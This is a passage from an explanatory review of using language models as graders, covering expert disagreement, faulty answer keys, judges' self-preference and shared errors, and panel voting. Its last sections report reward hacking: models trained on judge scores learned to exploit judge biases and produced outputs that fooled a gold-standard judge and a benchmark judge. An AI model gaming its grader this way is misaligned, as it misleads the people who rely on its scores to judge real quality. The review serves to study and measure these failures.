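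Three large disagreements remained, one of them about interpretation. Another concerned a critique of the view that only active interference by others makes people unfree. The critique argues that someone born without legs and someone whose legs the government removed at birth must be equally free. Overall scores ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison. The third concerned forced ethnic mixing of housing, and whether a short appeal to people's right to choose where they live tells the position's author anything new. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70. Rating arguments thus removes much of the disagreement about conclusions, but some of it returns when an argument rests on an intuition.

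By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even a model with the best possible judgement would not reach 100. The team estimates the ceiling at about 85, based on how closely the raters agree.

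The newest results come from *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which combines three tests into one score. LMCA counts for 60% of the score, and the other two tests count for 20% each. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent with each other, and the other is a set of decision-theory questions. On August 10, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score of the models tested, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The other two tests can contribute at most 40 points, so LMCA must have contributed at least 33.6 of its possible 60, which means an LMCA score of at least 56. The team expects models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about August 2027.

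The decision-theory questions come from a neighbouring part of philosophy, but they have right answers, and a second expert checked each one. Epoch AI reports a ceiling at or close to 100% for them, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right. Models have come closest to the ceiling on the part of the index where a grader can look up the answer.

The estimate of 85 depends on who did the rating. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the critiques, and the other raters supplied about a third of the ratings. The raters also work on related questions and know each other's views. Philosophers from another tradition might agree among themselves just as well but give different scores. A model could therefore approach 85 by learning this group's preferences, much as PrecepTron, which was tuned on one panel of physicians, learned to grade as they do. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other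 raters might have produced different results.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Experts can be wrong even on questions with a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), which tests models on research problems in theoretical physics, at first counted several answers from OpenAI's Astra as wrong. A further check with the experts found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answers matched every corrected solution, which left it with one failure in the main version of the test. A judge using the original solutions as references would have marked those correct answers wrong.

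*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) proposes sorting apparent errors into three groups before counting them: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a correct answer (often because it was in a different but equivalent form), or the question or its reference solution was faulty. Only the first group is evidence about the model, but an ordinary benchmark score combines all three.

Researchers usually find bad answer keys by looking at questions that models get "wrong" suspiciously often. *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) flagged exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. A manual check then found two wrong keys in a high-school statistics exam, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) used statistical patterns in models'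 answers to guide an expert, who found 16 faulty questions that an earlier clean-up had missed. Many keys in one group treated percentage changes as linear. By that reasoning, a $1,000 machine that loses 10% of its value each year would be worth $800 after two years, but the correct value is $810.

Hard questions for experts are especially likely to have wrong reference answers, because few people can check them. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-written test Humanity's Last Exam, cites an estimate that about 30% of the original test's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. It corrects some questions and sets others aside as disputed.

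In medicine, plainly wrong answer keys may be less common than debatable ones. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 multiple-choice questions, most of which the tested models had disagreed on or gotten wrong. A second reviewer was told to defend the published key, and an objection counted only if that reviewer also rejected the key. Of the 445 questions on which the leading models disagreed, 60 had keys that failed the audit. Four of these keys were wrong, two were outdated, 15 had an equally defensible alternative, and 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

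Removing all 125 questions that failed the audit raised every model's score by two to three percentage points and hardly changed the ranking of the twelve models. Wrong answer keys therefore matter less for ranking models than for grading a single answer or measuring the last few points at the top of a scale. The auditor was also a language model, so its verdicts are not an independent standard. At least eight models gave the same answer on 94 of the questions that every model failed, and the audit rejected the key for 59 of those 94. The experts may have been wrong on those 59, or the models and the auditor may have made the same mistake.

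People re-examine an answer key mainly when a strong model disagrees with it, so errors that experts and models share tend to remain. Corrections also tend to raise the scores of the models whose answers prompted the check.

### Voting and discussion

The usual way to turn several grades into one standard is a majority vote. Under the simple model above, if three experts are each right 87% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time. Like an average score, this majority is easier to match than a single colleague's grade. A fourth, equally good expert would agree with the majority in 84% of cases, compared with 77.5% for a single colleague.

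Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, found this difference in practice. Ten physicians graded short answers to medical flashcards without discussing them. Their average kappa was 0.612 with each other and 0.709 when each physician was compared with the majority of the others. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 with the majority, which should be compared with the second figure and is slightly below the physicians' average. The judge also had the reference answer and was grading short answers, not long chains of reasoning.

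Majority voting relies on most experts being right and making independent mistakes. It cannot remove an error they share, and it counts a minority view as a mistake even when several views are defensible. It also needs at least three graders to settle a disagreement, and most HealthBench cases have only two.

Discussion can correct errors instead of just outvoting them, because one person who has noticed something can convince the rest. A second look by the same expert may achieve much of this. In the LMCA test, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by an average of 0.123, and double-checking them before the meetings reduced this to 0.077. The final average includes Cooper's own ratings, so some of the improvement was to be expected. However, discussion takes a lot of the experts' time, and their grades are no longer independent afterward, so high agreement at the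 end of a meeting can't be used in the formula for the ceiling.

Discussion also depends on experts being able to explain their grades. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. Nine experts had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, and later described their criteria in a questionnaire. The team edited a small Llama model to imitate each expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to a description of their background improved the match between model and expert in one case, made no difference in another and reduced it in the other seven. The experts may rely on knowledge they cannot put into words, or they may have rationalised their scores afterwards. The model was small and the editing method is unusual for this purpose, so a better judge might make more use of the same criteria. But Lin and colleagues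 make a reasonable case that disagreements between experts reflect different professional judgements, which a longer rubric is unlikely to remove.

### Comparing the judge with a held-out expert

Another remedy is to keep the disagreement and test whether the judge fits into the panel as well as a person would. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, run this test separately on items where people agree and items where they don't. Their data come from software engineering. In one set, six volunteers rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change.

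On the 200 most contested messages, GPT-4 agreed with the median human rating slightly more than individual volunteers did, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4's Krippendorff's alpha with the median was 0.63. When He and colleagues compared each volunteer with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.57. The volunteers' alpha with each other was only 0.40, but comparing that with GPT-4's score is misleading because a median of six ratings varies less than one person's rating.

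Looking only at contested items creates a second problem. Items count as contested because their human ratings diverge, so selecting them makes the human raters look inconsistent. The judge's ratings play no part in the selection, so the judge is not put at the same disadvantage. To measure this effect, the team took summaries of computer code with three human ratings each, treated one person as the judge, and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. This human "judge" appeared to beat the other raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, more than GPT-4-turbo's leads of 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. A result that appears superhuman on contested items therefore needs this kind of control before anyone relies on it.

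Across all 400 commit messages, the newer judges Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached between 0.60 and 0.64 when grading the quality of the explanation, compared with 0.78 for a held-out person and 0.75 for the original GPT-4 judge. They also fell short on messages that all six volunteers had rated identically, where human disagreement cannot explain the gap.

The held-out comparison does not require a single right label, so it suits law and philosophy as well as medicine. But it requires several grades for every item. He et al. think the comparison needs at least four people to work properly, and most expert datasets have fewer. It also assumes that the panel grades well, so a judge that shares the panel's errors passes more easily than one that corrects them.

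### Predicting the split and choosing what to send to people

A judge can also predict how a whole group of experts would grade an answer instead of giving one verdict. If 60% of physicians would pass a response, the correct prediction is 60%, and the physicians' disagreement no longer counts as the judge's error. What remains is the judge's ignorance of how they would divide. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two with

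$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I(y;p)$$

where $m$ is the current best estimate of the experts' split, $p$ is the true split and $y$ is the next expert's label. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the disagreement one expects among the experts. The second is how much one more label would reveal about the split, so it measures ignorance.

Suppose the best estimate for each of two responses is that physicians would split evenly between pass and fail. The first estimate comes from 100 physicians who split 50 to 50, and the second comes only from the judge's guess. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both. If the judge's guess is as informative as five physicians' labels, the ignorance term is about 0.007 bits for the first response and 0.13 bits for the second. Another physician's label would therefore add much more information about the second response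 than the first, but a system that sends people the cases with the highest total uncertainty would treat them alike.

Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people each had decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how the people would divide. Lail then used each rule to choose a tenth of the pairs for extra labels. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, a difference from the ignorance rule too small to matter. The judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the pairs, so they differed almost only in how many labels they had. The method might do better in a field where a judge's familiarity varies much more between areas, but this has not been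 shown.

Predicting how experts will split on an item assumes that they form a well-defined group, and checking the prediction requires many experts. With 100 labels per item, researchers can tell a 60% split from an 80% one, but with only two, as in most of HealthBench, they can check only whether the predictions are right on average across items.

A judge's stated confidence is a poor way to identify the hard cases that should go to people. In another of Lail's tests, the same model predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. It stated a confidence of 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was detailed enough to make its predictions almost perfect. Philipp and colleagues allowed both physicians and judges to abstain if they could not grade an answer. The physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder,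 while seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.51% of cases, and two of the strongest never did. A hospital or court that wants people to check the difficult cases would therefore have to choose them by other signs, such as missing context in the question or disagreement between the first two experts to review it.

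## Do judges favour models like themselves, or share their mistakes?

Having four experts grade every item is expensive, so it is easier to use four models. A panel of experts is useful because its members mostly make mistakes on different cases, but models trained on much the same text may make mistakes on the same ones. A judge may also be lenient towards text that resembles its own.

Suppose a judge passes the metformin trace despite its false claim about kidney damage. It may have been lenient because it wrote the trace itself (self-preference) or because a model from the same developer did (family preference). Or it may have the same fact wrong, in which case it would pass the claim whoever wrote it, even a doctor. Using a judge from another company deals with both kinds of favouritism, but it deals with the shared mistake only if that company's model has the fact right.

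### How much of a preference is bias

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's and prefers its own 70% of the time, while experts who see the same pairs prefer the judge's answers 62% of the time. The judge's bias is then 8 points. The other 12 points of its lead over an even split come from better answers.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured self-preference by this subtraction. Its "gold judgments" came from three other models, not from experts, though the three agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs. The gold judgments favoured Qwen2.5-72B's answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 54.5% of the time. As a judge, Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, about 2 points less often than the gold judgments did. Without the gold judgments, Qwen's 52.3% would have looked like mild favouritism, especially since Llama preferred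 Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time.

The team found much more bias in small models. With Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, it was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. However, incompetence can show up as bias in this subtraction. A judge that chose at random would prefer its own answers half the time. If those answers won 5% of the time under the gold judgments, the judge's measured bias would be 45 points, even though it favoured neither model. A tiny model's answers probably lose to a 70-billion-parameter model's most of the time, so this could explain much of the 41.7 points.

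*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour models from their own family. Judges from four families of open models made 9,312 comparisons of answers from the same four families, and no judge graded its own answers. The study measured bias by holding the answers fixed and comparing the judges, because judges in general rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Simply measuring how much more support each judge gave its own family than the others showed a bias of 16 points for the Qwen judge and none for the Yi judge, but the general difference in ratings had inflated Qwen's figure and hidden Yi's bias.

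| Answers from | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(Rounding explains the small mismatch for Llama.) All four families scored higher with their own judge, by an average of 6.7 points. Two researchers also compared some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. On the 248 items where they agreed and the data were complete, the advantage was just as large after controlling for their verdict. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.48), so differences in quality that they missed could still account for part of the advantage.

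These judges were also erratic, and swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. A judge that picks the same answer with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order, will change its verdict after a swap with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. Gemma's rate was 78.8%, which shows that it was largely following the order. The team counted every reversal as a tie, which removes the position bias but also makes any real preference look weaker. On the pairs where the judge chose consistently, the family lift was 21 points, but these pairs are a selected group, so the figure can't be taken as the true size of the effect.

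### Controlling for human scores

Another way to remove quality is to predict a judge's score from people's scores and see what is left over. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each answer on up to six criteria, such as completeness and logical correctness, and the same nine models then scored all the answers. Leaving out an adjustment for each criterion, the regression is

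$$\tilde{S} = a_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{family}]$$

where $\tilde{S}$ is the judge's score and $S$ the average human score. The term $a_j$ allows for a judge that is strict or lenient with everyone, and $\beta_j$ for how closely it follows the human scores. The bracketed terms are 1 if the answer comes from the judge itself or from another model in its family, and 0 otherwise. In an illustration from the paper, with $a_j$ at zero, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

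The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers significantly higher scores than the human ratings predicted. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to a source text. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also small.

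The human scores were noisy (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), so the regression controls for only part of the difference in quality. The rest can be counted as self-preference, which would make a strong model look biased towards itself and a weak model look biased against itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found roughly this pattern, and they acknowledge that noise could inflate their estimates. Their main results held when they excluded the weakest models' answers, and again when they replaced the human scores with other models' scores.

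*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a more general version of this approach. The method tests whether the gap between two models' scores depends on who is grading, and reports the uncertainty in the result. The paper demonstrates it on simulated data, so it provides no evidence about real judges.

### Criteria that a program can check

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the noise in human scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used two sets of them, one with instructions such as "no commas" and the other with programming problems that had 5,685 tests. Twelve models produced responses and then judged whether each response met each criterion, and a program determined the correct verdicts.

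The team measured how often each judge wrongly passed responses on criteria they had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for those of unrelated models. For example, a judge with rates of 12% and 8% has a ratio of 1.5. On the written instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On the programming tests, most judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20.

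That figure is weaker evidence of favouritism than it sounds. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time and rarely passed other models' faulty code, so the figure is relative to a very low rate. GPT-5 may also have been repeating a mistake instead of favouring itself. If it misreads a problem and writes faulty code, it may misread the problem the same way when it grades the code.

To rule out the possibility that GPT-5's failures were simply harder to spot, Pombal and colleagues counted only tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code, depending on the other model. Using the same tests makes the difficulty equal, but GPT-5's code would still follow GPT-5's misreading. Another judge, GPT-oss-120B, had a higher ratio for GPT-5's failures (9.0) than for its own (6.0), which self-preference can't explain. The high ratios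 appeared on code, where a judge has to work out what the program does, but not on commas, which it only has to notice. These results fit shared mistakes at least as well as favouritism.

For medicine, the team used HealthBench, where a program can't check the answers, and took the majority vote of five large judges from different families as the standard. After adjustment for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5's scores for its own answers were 4.6 points out of 100 too high, and those of the small model Gemma 3 4B were nearly 11 points too high. Both Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with other models'. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about following instructions, so it may be worst in the parts of a medical answer that are hardest to check.

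### Why a judge might favour its own kind of text

The best-supported explanation is that judges prefer wording they find predictable. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each response. The typical probability per token was about 50% for text from the judge's own family and 25% for other families. Adding this measure to the statistical model cut the family effect by 61%. Predictability may not cause the preference, though, because judges might also assign higher probabilities to good answers.

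In a more direct test of wording, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same lively style, keeping the content. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in the version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Wording therefore seems to matter, but some self-preference remained. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges were more lenient towards their own code even when the comparison covered only highly predictable text.

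A judge might also recognise its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked each open model whether it had written a given response. On code, the average ratio was 1.88 for responses that the judge correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. Recognition may not be the cause of this difference, because a judge could be using a text's predictability both to identify it and to grade it.

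Judges seem to favour their own answers about as much whether or not they know which model wrote them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced this effect by about 8%. When the ranking rubric was removed, seven of the eight judges still favoured themselves.

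Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 image-processing models write captions, then score their own and one another's. All 12 favoured their own captions, even after the team adjusted for each model's strictness as a judge and average score as a writer. Some related models also favoured each other, which the researchers tentatively attribute to reused components and overlapping training data.

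Thinking for longer doesn't appear to remove the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before checking the written instructions, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from about 1.0 to about 1.6. Both can rise together if a judge improves more at catching other models' failures than at catching its own.

### Why the results conflict

In medicine, Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference among leading judges while developing PrecepTron, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found it in every judge. Buckley and colleagues compared the judges' scores on a fixed scale with physicians' scores, whereas the other study had models rank answers and compared each judge with other models. When two answers are about equally good, a judge that scores them separately can give both the same mark, but a judge that ranks them has to put one first, and a slight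 preference for familiar wording may decide which. Pombal and colleagues compared the two methods using open models and found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in rubric grading.

Using outside judges as the standard can also make self-preference look larger than it is. Suppose eight equally good models each rank all eight answers and put their own first. The other seven models then give each model's answer an average rank of 5, whereas an impartial judge would give it 4.5 on average. A model's own bias accounts for 3.5 of the 4 places between its ranking of itself and the others' ranking of it, and the other models' biases account for the remaining 0.5.

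Some models mark themselves down in one study and up in another, which may be because the studies graded different material. The Llama 4 judges were lenient towards their own code but strict with their own medical answers. Weak judges can also seem to favour themselves in comparisons, because they choose almost at random, and seem biased against themselves in a regression that doesn't fully control for answer quality.

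A judge can prefer text written by models over text written by people without favouring any particular model family. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a report on tuning a judge with the LMCA ratings of philosophical critiques, gives the clearest numbers on this preference. It reports how the open model Qwen 3.6-27B, before tuning, scored 100 critiques that the researchers' expert had rated at 0.1 or less out of 1.

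| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score from the untuned judge | Share scored 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% |

The judge may have taken fluent, confident writing as a sign of quality. But other judge models had filtered the model-written critiques before they entered the dataset, so the bad ones that remained were more likely to be the kind that judges overrate. Rewording the critiques hardly changed the judge's scores, which is evidence against particular phrases being the cause, but features that rewording preserves, such as a tidy structure, could still be.

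Epoch AI avoided this selection problem in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), where it gave recent models tasks from its own research. The models preferred their own output to better human work, so quality cannot explain the preference. The study does not show whether the models were biased towards their own text or failed to recognise what made the human work better.

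A judge can also be more accurate on model-written text without being more generous to it. Mao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by at least two points on 12.8% of model-written mathematics solutions and 28.7% of students' solutions to the same problems. The students' steps were less predictable to a language model, and changing their style didn't close the gap. In *BenGER*, however, judges agreed with reviewers less on model-written legal answers than on human-written ones. The difference may arise because models' errors in school mathematics follow familiar patterns, while a fluent legal argument can hide an error that takes expertise to find.

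### Models that make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

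Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities models give to each option. It also found that judges favour models whose answers are similar to their own.

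Random choice is a low baseline for how often models pick the same wrong answer, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Errors in the answer key can also make good models appear to share a mistake when they agree on the right answer. But these explanations don't make a panel of such models any more independent on questions where they share a real mistake.

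Kim and colleagues tested how shared mistakes affect grading by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80. On the 20 questions that both get wrong, they choose the same option 12 times. The judge marks those 12 answers correct, so the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. Suppose a stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. The judge marks its other 10 correct answers wrong. If the stronger model shares the judge's error on 6 of the 10 questions that both get wrong, it scores 86. The judge's scores for the two models therefore differ by 14 points, although the real difference is 30.

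In the experiments, judges gave weaker models too much credit, particularly models from the same company, and gave stronger models too little. Style could not have affected these grades, because each "judge" was only a list of answers. Some of the apparent preference for models from the same family in other studies could therefore come from shared mistakes.

### What a panel's agreement is worth

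As with experts, a majority vote helps only if judges make different mistakes. Take three judges, each right on 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Now suppose that in half of the cases all three give one common verdict, which is right 80% of the time, and that they are independent in the other half. The majority is then right in

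$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.896 = 0.848$$

or 84.8% of cases. The panel has lost half of what it gained over a single judge.

The damage is greater when people treat a unanimous verdict as proof. With independent judges, all three agree in 52% of cases, and 1.5% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the common verdicts, they agree in 76% of cases, and 13.7% of those are wrong. The panel looks more certain, but its unanimous verdicts are about nine times as likely to be wrong.

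Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. They labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the collection that Lail used, and the label that most of the 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, $\bar{\phi}$, into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

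For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above about 2.6. The three judges in the example, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 1.5 votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

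Some of these errors may be defensible, because judges are all marked wrong when they side with a large minority of people. Kohli's data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The nine judges were worth 2.7 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench, where one of two responses counts as correct. All of these tasks ask for a short verdict, however, and judges might differ more from one another when grading a long argument.

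### Which remedies help

The usual remedy is to combine judges from several model families, which works better against favouritism than against shared mistakes. Pombal and colleagues replaced each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different families. On code, the ratio fell from 20 to 4 for GPT-5's failures and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the written instructions, the vote made no significant difference. Koyama and colleagues also reduced self-preference by combining judges.

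In Kohli's panel, judges' errors were almost as correlated between model families (about 0.39) as within them (about 0.44). The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes, because the better judges failed on the same hard items. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy or estimating its typical errors recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Having the judges reason before they answered made their errors slightly more alike.

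The make-up of a panel can still change which model wins. When one judge in Awuni and colleagues' panel came from the same family as one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel. Any change of judges would cause some of this difference, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. But the difference is large enough that a company choosing between its own model and a competitor's should not use a panel that includes one of its own models.

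Reference answers address shared mistakes more directly because they give judges information they lack, which is why an expert's solution helped GPT-4o so much on questions it had failed. A reference written by another model can't be relied on for this, because it may contain the same mistake. References also do little to reduce favouritism when many answers are acceptable. Koyama and colleagues gave their judges human-written captions for comparison, and all 12 judges still favoured their own captions.

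Tuning a judge on expert scores can stop it from scoring bad work too highly. After training on several hundred rated critiques, the Qwen judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gave no worthless critique a score of 0.9 or more, regardless of who wrote it. It also ranked unseen critiques better, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, so it hadn't just become harsher. Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. But tuning also passes on to the judge any mistakes in the experts' scores.

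Human audits are still needed to estimate the size of any of these effects. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and graded model against known answers, because a correction that suits one model may not suit related models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest estimating a judge's bias on a sample with human scores and subtracting it from the judge's other scores. Like Jain and colleagues' correction, this adjusts a model's average but not the grades of individual answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the graded model, no correction can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

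Checking only the cases on which judges disagree might save auditors time, but it can miss most of the errors, so an audit also needs a random sample of the cases on which every judge agrees. In the example with three judges, auditors would check only 24% of the cases but find fewer than a third of the errors, because the rest are in the unanimous verdicts. In Kohli's experiment, checking the disagreements would have found about 90% of the panel's errors, but people would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items.

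## Do the grades keep their meaning when a model is trained on them?

An audit measures how accurate a judge is on the outputs that people checked. Once developers use the judge's scores as a reward to train a model, the model's outputs change to include more of whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not it deserves a high score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

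### Why an accurate judge can be a poor reward

Suppose a judge's score is the output's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. If an output scores $z$ points above average, its expected advantage in quality is

$$z\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the error. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is error, so an output that scores 4 points above average is really about 2 points better.

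Such a judge would seem reasonably accurate in an ordinary test, because its scores correlate with quality at 0.71. But suppose it picks the best of 100 outputs whose quality has a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score will be about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. A perfect judge would have picked an output whose quality was 2.5 points above average.

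In this model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so searching harder for high scores never lowers that expected quality. But a real judge can give worse results when it has more solutions to choose from, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did beyond about 400.

One reason grades can lose their meaning in training is that some grading errors are rare but very large. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a feature that earns the output full marks whatever its quality. A test on 1,000 ordinary outputs has about a 90% chance of including no output with that feature. A long training run may produce millions of outputs, and each time the feature turns up, the reward makes it more common.

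Errors can also all point the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality, $B$ the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a liking for long answers, and $\epsilon$ random noise. As in measurement, noise mostly averages out and a bias does not, so a model in training can learn to exploit the bias. Suppose each extra disclaimer makes an answer 0.2 points worse, but the judge's bias towards disclaimers is worth 0.5 points. Each one then raises the score by 0.3. After ten disclaimers, the score is 3 points higher and the answer is 2 points worse.

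### Judges that reason before they score

The March 2026 study *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this on general requests with no checkable answer. The researchers used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges reasoned before giving a score, while others scored straight away. The researchers then used the small judges to train three models for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold-standard judge graded those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

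Most of the models trained with judges that scored straight away eventually got close to the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but training ended in severe reward hacking with judges of every size. Penalising the models for moving far from their starting point didn't prevent it.

Models trained with judges that reasoned before grading also kept improving according to the gold-standard judge. The table shows how closely five of the small judges agreed with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha), and whether the models trained with them ended with high gold-standard scores.

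| Judge used in training | Agreement on ordinary answers | High gold-standard scores at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores straight away | 0.88 | No |
| 14B, scores straight away, with a rubric | 0.90 | No |
| 8B, reasons first, never saw the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 0.86 | No |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from that reasoning | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from that reasoning | 0.89 | Yes |

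A judge's agreement on ordinary answers did not predict whether training on its grades would lead to reward hacking. Training with the highest-agreement judge did, while training with a much smaller judge that had lower agreement did not appear to.

However, the apparent success came partly from outputs that misled the gold-standard judge as well. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular benchmark called Arena-Hard. A Llama model with only eight billion parameters scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 with 85.2%. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the outputs. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times, but this did not fix it.

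The small reasoning judges may have learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses as well as its reasoning. That would explain why some outputs got undeserved high grades from both them and the gold-standard judge, while models trained by the other judges scored well only with the judge that had trained them. The study therefore doesn't establish that reasoning judges produce better models, even though they clearly did by its main measure.

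### When similar judges set both the reward and the test

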